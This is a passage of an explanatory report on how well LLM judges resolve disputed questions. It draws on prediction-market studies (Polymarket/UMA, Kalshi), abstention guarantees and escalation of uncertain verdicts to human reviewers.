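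The difference is modest, and the judge abstained on many cases where people mostly agreed. But 81.5% overstates that agreement because the groups of raters were small. If every rater had answered by tossing a coin, the majority share would still have averaged about 69% to 75%. The abstentions were probably a mix of contested cases and clear ones that were hard for the judge.

A strict threshold also has to exclude contested cases for an arithmetic reason. Most Chatbot Arena comparisons have a label from only one person. If people split 55 to 45 on a case, no judge can match one person's label more than 55% of the time. Suppose a judge matches 90% of the labels on all other cases. It can then reach 85% agreement overall only if at most one in seven of the cases it accepts is split 55 to 45.

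A high rate of agreement after abstention may be a poor guide to how a judge handles contested questions, because the judge may have abstained on most of them. Suppose a judge rules on 680 of 800 plain cases but only 20 of 200 contested ones. Its coverage is 70% overall but 10% on the contested cases. Anyone using it for disputes about the minimum wage needs the second figure, so developers should report both.

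How to handle the remaining cases depends on why the judge was unsure. If it lacked evidence, it can look for more. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again before it abstains. If the criterion was unclear, the user can define it and resubmit the case. The method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist that is very likely to contain the answer people prefer, and picks one answer only when the statistics support it. In a dispute over values, someone still has to choose from that shortlist.

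The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that the judge shares with the people who supplied the labels, such as those that come from both favoring confident prose. Suppose the judge accepts 200 cases and disagrees with the labels on 12, so it stays within the 10% limit. If the judge and the labels are both wrong on another 40 cases, the judge's true error rate is between 20% and 26%, depending on how many of the 12 disagreements are its mistakes.

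The calculation works with any kind of label. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* calibrates against answers known to be correct, so its guarantee limits the judge's errors rather than its disagreement with people. For disputes about facts, later outcomes can provide such labels, as they do for the prediction markets in the next section.

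## How do judges perform on disputes that are later settled?

Prediction markets offer a useful test of LLM judges. On these sites, people bet on events such as elections and price movements. In the simplest markets, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Before the site can pay anyone, someone has to rule on what happened, however ambiguous the question is. The ruling stays on record, so researchers can later put the same question to an LLM judge and compare the two answers.

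The two main studies use prediction markets that settle questions differently. Kalshi's staff decide outcomes using sources named in advance, while Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA, an outside service whose token holders vote on them.

### How a dispute reaches a vote

On Polymarket, anyone can propose a verdict by putting down a deposit. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. UMA (2025) reports that 98.2% of proposals go unchallenged. When a dispute reaches a vote, token holders choose between "yes", "no", "too early" and an even split of the money, and those with more tokens have more votes. According to DL News, the votes stay secret until polling ends, and voters who opposed the majority pay a penalty.

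The dispute over "a suit", the earlier example of an unclear criterion, went through this process. The question was whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He wore the disputed outfit at a NATO summit in June. According to Bankless, someone proposed "yes", opponents challenged that and proposed "no", and the other side then challenged "no". In the final vote, 93.25% of the voting power went to "no" and 5.44% to "yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. By then, people had traded $242 million on the question.

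Both answers to whether Zelenskyy had worn a suit had some support. a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail* notes that the BBC and the New York Post had called the outfit a suit. But Polymarket stated that credible reporting had reached no consensus, according to Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. An identical market in May had ended in "no" although Zelenskyy had worn similar clothes. Two judges that agreed on every fact could have reached opposite verdicts if one followed ordinary usage and the other followed the May precedent.

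A dispute in 2026 involved a different ambiguity. The company Strategy sold some bitcoin in the last week of May but disclosed the sale on June 1, and the market's question was whether it would sell any by May 31. Voters had to decide whether the sale itself counted or only its confirmation, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* explains. "No" received 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

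UMA reports that over 80% of disputes arise because someone proposed a verdict too early, and that only about 0.4% of all proposals are challenged as incorrect.

### Do models agree with the votes?

Wen and colleagues, whose results for Qwen Max came up earlier, compared five models with the final rulings on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models could search the web, and the prompt told them to use only information available before the ruling. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted:

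| Model | Agreed with the ruling | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four questions separate the top three models, so their order means little.

It is hard to tell how good 90% is because Wen and colleagues give no simple baseline, such as how often a judge that always answered "no" would have matched the rulings. The market price would be a stronger baseline. Shares in "yes" never rose above 20 cents in the last stage of the suit dispute, and they fell below one cent in the Strategy dispute, so a judge that copied the traders' favorite would have matched both rulings without reading the rules. We can't tell from two famous cases how well this works in general, but the comparison would be easy to make because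 Polymarket's records include prices.

The models may also have seen the answers. They ran their searches after the rulings, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to ignore later information. If a model copied the published ruling on half of the questions, 90% agreement overall would mean only 80% on the other half. The study doesn't measure how often models copied rulings, but it probably wasn't routine, since the version of GPT-4o built for web search agreed with the rulings least often.

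It is also unclear how many of the 259 questions were still contested when they were settled. If a first proposal came too early, the answer may have been obvious a week later. UMA puts the share of such disputes at 80%. If that share applies to this collection and a model matched the ruling on 98% of them, it would need to match only 56% of the rest, little better than chance, to reach 89.6% overall. These inputs are guesses, but they show why the study should have reported disputes over timing separately. Some of the questions may never have reached a vote. The typical record in the study shows a single challenge, then a new proposal and a resolution, while the suit and Strategy disputes each involved two challenged proposals.

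### Agreement with a vote is not accuracy

Even a perfect match with the rulings would show accuracy only if the rulings were right. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that gives some reasons to doubt them. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts held more than half of the votes. At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had bet on the result.

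The foundation that oversees UMA replied that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. One voter who bets on the disputes he helps decide argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes researching. A stake may make voters more careful, but it also gives them a reason to prefer one answer.

The penalty for voting with the minority is meant to discourage careless votes, but it also rewards people for guessing what others will choose. A 93% majority may therefore reflect shared expectations as much as independent agreement about the rules.

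When a model disagrees with such a vote, either could be wrong. DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with the ruling on 27 questions. The most informative next step would be to have people with no stake in the outcome decide those 27 without seeing either verdict, which would take far less work than reviewing the whole collection.

### Can models tell which questions will cause a dispute?

To see whether disputes could be prevented, Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which questions people would dispute. The models read the rules of 549 questions that people later disputed and 549 that they didn't. Random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

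Wen and colleagues infer that unclear wording isn't a decisive cause of disputes. That goes too far, because the models may have been bad at recognizing unclear wording. GPT-4o's result is too far below 50% to be chance. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 26% of the disputed questions and 46% of the undisputed ones, so reversing its answers would have given 60% accuracy, higher than any of the models achieved. The rules apparently contain some information about future disputes, which GPT-4o interpreted backwards. Timing disputes also depend on how impatient the proposers are, which can't be determined from the rules.

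### Accuracy on 1,189 Kalshi questions

The larger study covers settled questions in general rather than disputes specifically. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a 2026 thesis by Tarun Kota of Yale University, uses 1,189 yes/no questions from Kalshi that closed after May 1, 2025. It treats Kalshi's rulings as the correct answers. It doesn't report how many of the questions had been disputed.

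DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a model from OpenAI acted as judges. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten web sources, published no later than a day after the question was resolved. The sources could report the outcome, because the judges' task was to find out what happened rather than predict it. Each judge answered yes or no, gave its reasons and stated its confidence.

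Individually, the judges were right on 81.2% to 82.4% of the questions. Always answering "no" would have been right on 59%. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.4%. The table covers the categories with at least 20 questions:

| Category | Questions | Best single judge | Confidence-weighted vote | Judges split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 13% |
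| Sports | 269 | 92.2% | 92.9% | 13% |
| Elections | 80 | 95.0% | 91.3% | 14% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12% |
| World | 29 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 7% |
| Mentions (whether someone says a given word) | 52 | 76.9% | 80.8% | 19% |
| Politics | 311 | 76.2% | 79.4% | 24% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 77.8% | 70.4% | 26% |
| Economics | 21 | 57.1% | 66.7% | 29% |
| Crypto | 59 | 67.8% | 66.1% | 19% |
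| Companies | 50 | 62.0% | 58.0% | 20% |

The best single judge varies between categories, and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. Most categories also contain few questions. On elections, for example, the best judge got only three more questions right than the judges' vote did.

Judges don't necessarily do worst in the categories on which people disagree most. Many of the errors that Kota describes came from missing evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but all ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three judges answered "no". Another question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but the sources listed other hosts and not him, and all three judges again answered "no". They had no option to say that the evidence was insufficient.

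Other errors came from how the judges read a rule. One question was whether the first budget bill of a certain type to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health program for people with low incomes. The sources suggested cuts of about $825 billion, but none confirmed that a bill had become law. All three judges therefore answered "no", but Kalshi ruled "yes". The judges required explicit confirmation, and a similar reading won the vote in the Strategy dispute, so whether such caution matches the ruling can differ between sites.

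### Shared errors and voting

Voting helped so little because the judges often made the same errors. The correlations between their errors were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. For three judges that are each 82% accurate and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the voting model explained earlier predicts 82.9% accuracy, the same accuracy Kota observed.

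The confidence-weighted vote got 12 more questions right than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the thesis only tests differences between panels, not between a panel and DeepSeek alone. A user paying for three judges instead of one would probably want stronger evidence.

The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, because Kalshi often splits one market into several questions, such as whether each of several companies will go public. Questions from the same market share much of their evidence, so they are less informative than the same number of unrelated ones. When Kota kept only one question per market, the independent panel's accuracy barely changed, at 81.9%.

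### Did persuasion make deliberation worse?

Kota also had the judges deliberate. Each judge answered, read the other two judges' anonymized answers and reasons, and answered again. The majority answer in the second round was right on 76.1% of the questions, about seven points below the independent panel. According to Kota, confident judges with wrong answers persuaded judges with right answers to switch.

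Kota's own counts rule this out as the main cause. The judges revised only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if every harmful revision had changed the panel's verdict and no helpful one had, the panel would have lost 45 questions, or 3.8 points. DeepSeek gained six right answers from its revisions, yet its final accuracy was 5.7 points lower than when it worked alone.

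Most of the loss was there before the judges read each other's reasons. When all three agreed in the first round, they were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for unanimous judges in the independent panel. Kota describes the first round as identical to the independent setup, but something must have differed between the two runs. Kota wrote separate prompts for the deliberating judges, which may have changed their first answers. The models may also have differed. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's text and GPT-4o in its tables, so readers can't tell which one took part in either run.

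The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether judges persuade each other to abandon correct answers. But deliberation doesn't seem worthwhile in this setting, because the judges rarely changed their answers, and the changes were as likely to make them worse as better.

### What Chainlink and UMA report about their own resolvers

Two companies that supply verdicts to prediction markets have tested their own LLM judges. One is Chainlink, which provides outside data, such as prices, to programs that run on blockchains. In its test, described in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025), GPT-4o searched the web and ruled on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. It matched the final result 89.3% of the time overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics.

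GPT-4o had particular trouble with questions about time, such as whether Elon Musk had posted about a cryptocurrency more than three times in March, or whether one announcement had come before another. Rewriting questions to include explicit dates improved its accuracy, though Vass and colleagues don't report by how much. They tested only markets with over $100,000 in trading. Kota points out that such markets attract more news coverage, and that GPT-4o may have learned some outcomes in training.

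UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot decides whether to search the web for an answer or write a program that takes it from a data source, such as a cryptocurrency exchange. Another component checks the result and can trigger a second attempt. In June 2025, UMA reported that the bot was about 78% accurate over more than 3,000 markets. An earlier version, described in UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025), had reached about 60%.

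UMA also reports 95% accuracy on markets that ended in "yes" or "no", which excludes those that ended in "too early" or an even split. Nobody knows which markets will end that way when the bot has to answer, so a user would see accuracy closer to the 78%. The bot also compares its answers with market prices, so some of its accuracy may come from the traders.

The bot's accuracy varied by kind of question. It was right on 99.3% of sports and asset-price markets, where it could query the data directly. On markets about how often a speaker would say a certain word, it was right 72% of the time, even excluding those that ended in "too early". For these markets, the right recording is hard to find and transcripts are often poor.

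Kota's judges, which could use only web pages, were right on 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions. The questions and models differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but access to the right data probably explains much of the gap.

All these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Independent tests matter more as the number of possible resolvers grows. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket plans to move new markets in November 2026 to a system that can take verdicts from UMA, Chainlink and other sources. Traders will then need to know which resolver a market uses before they bet, since two resolvers may read the same rule differently.

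### How much does escalation help?

UMA wants AI to propose verdicts and people to decide disputes. Kota's data make it possible to estimate what such a division of labor would achieve. In the independent panel, agreement between the judges was a strong sign that they were right. Their average confidence added a lot of information when they agreed, but none when they split:

| Judges' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Accuracy |
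|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split | High | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 58.18% |

Overall, split votes were right 57.8% of the time. If a user accepts only unanimous verdicts with high confidence, the panel decides 47% of the questions and people review the other 53%. The total error rate is then

total error = 0.474 × 0.021 + 0.526 × r

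where r is the reviewers' error rate on the questions they receive. The first part comes from the 12 wrong verdicts among the 563 that the user accepts. The table compares this policy with two others:

| Policy | Share reviewed | Total error if reviewers are always right | If they are right 90% of the time | If they are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every majority verdict | 0% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
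| Review split votes only | 18% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Review split votes and low confidence | 53% | 1% | 6% | 17% |

With perfect reviewers, the strictest policy reduces the error rate from 17% to 1%. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the error rate falls to 6%, and the reviewers make more than four-fifths of the remaining errors. With reviewers who are right only 70% of the time, the policy has almost no effect on the error rate, even though it sends them more than half of the questions. The user would then do better to review only the split votes, because when the judges agreed with low confidence they were right 75% of the time, more often than these reviewers. The cost rule in the previous section adds the price of each review to this comparison.

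The 97.87% may also be slightly too high for new questions. Kota separated high from low confidence at 0.91, the median confidence on the same 1,189 questions used to measure accuracy. A median isn't tuned to improve the result, so the distortion is probably small. But with 12 errors in 563 high-confidence questions, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 4%, and the repeated markets widen that range. The calibration procedure described earlier would test the threshold on separate cases and leave a safety margin.

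The judges' most confident verdicts probably came mainly from easy subjects such as sports. The judges split on 24% of political questions, about twice as often as on sports, so a site that specialized in politics would have to send more questions to reviewers. Some confident errors, such as the one about the television host, came from missing evidence. Kota suggests letting judges abstain, which would turn some of these errors into requests for more evidence.

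The reviewers' error rate on the escalated questions is the most important number in the calculation and also the least certain. UMA claims that its voters always arrive at the truth, but its only evidence is its own account of the votes. Many of the voters also bet on the site, so they may have a financial interest in the outcomes they decide.

The social network X uses a different safeguard for Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts. Poynter Institute's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* reports that bots now write about half of these notes, but X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. This rule makes the result harder for one camp to control than a token-weighted vote. However, a professional fact-checker might still disagree with a note that both sides find helpful.
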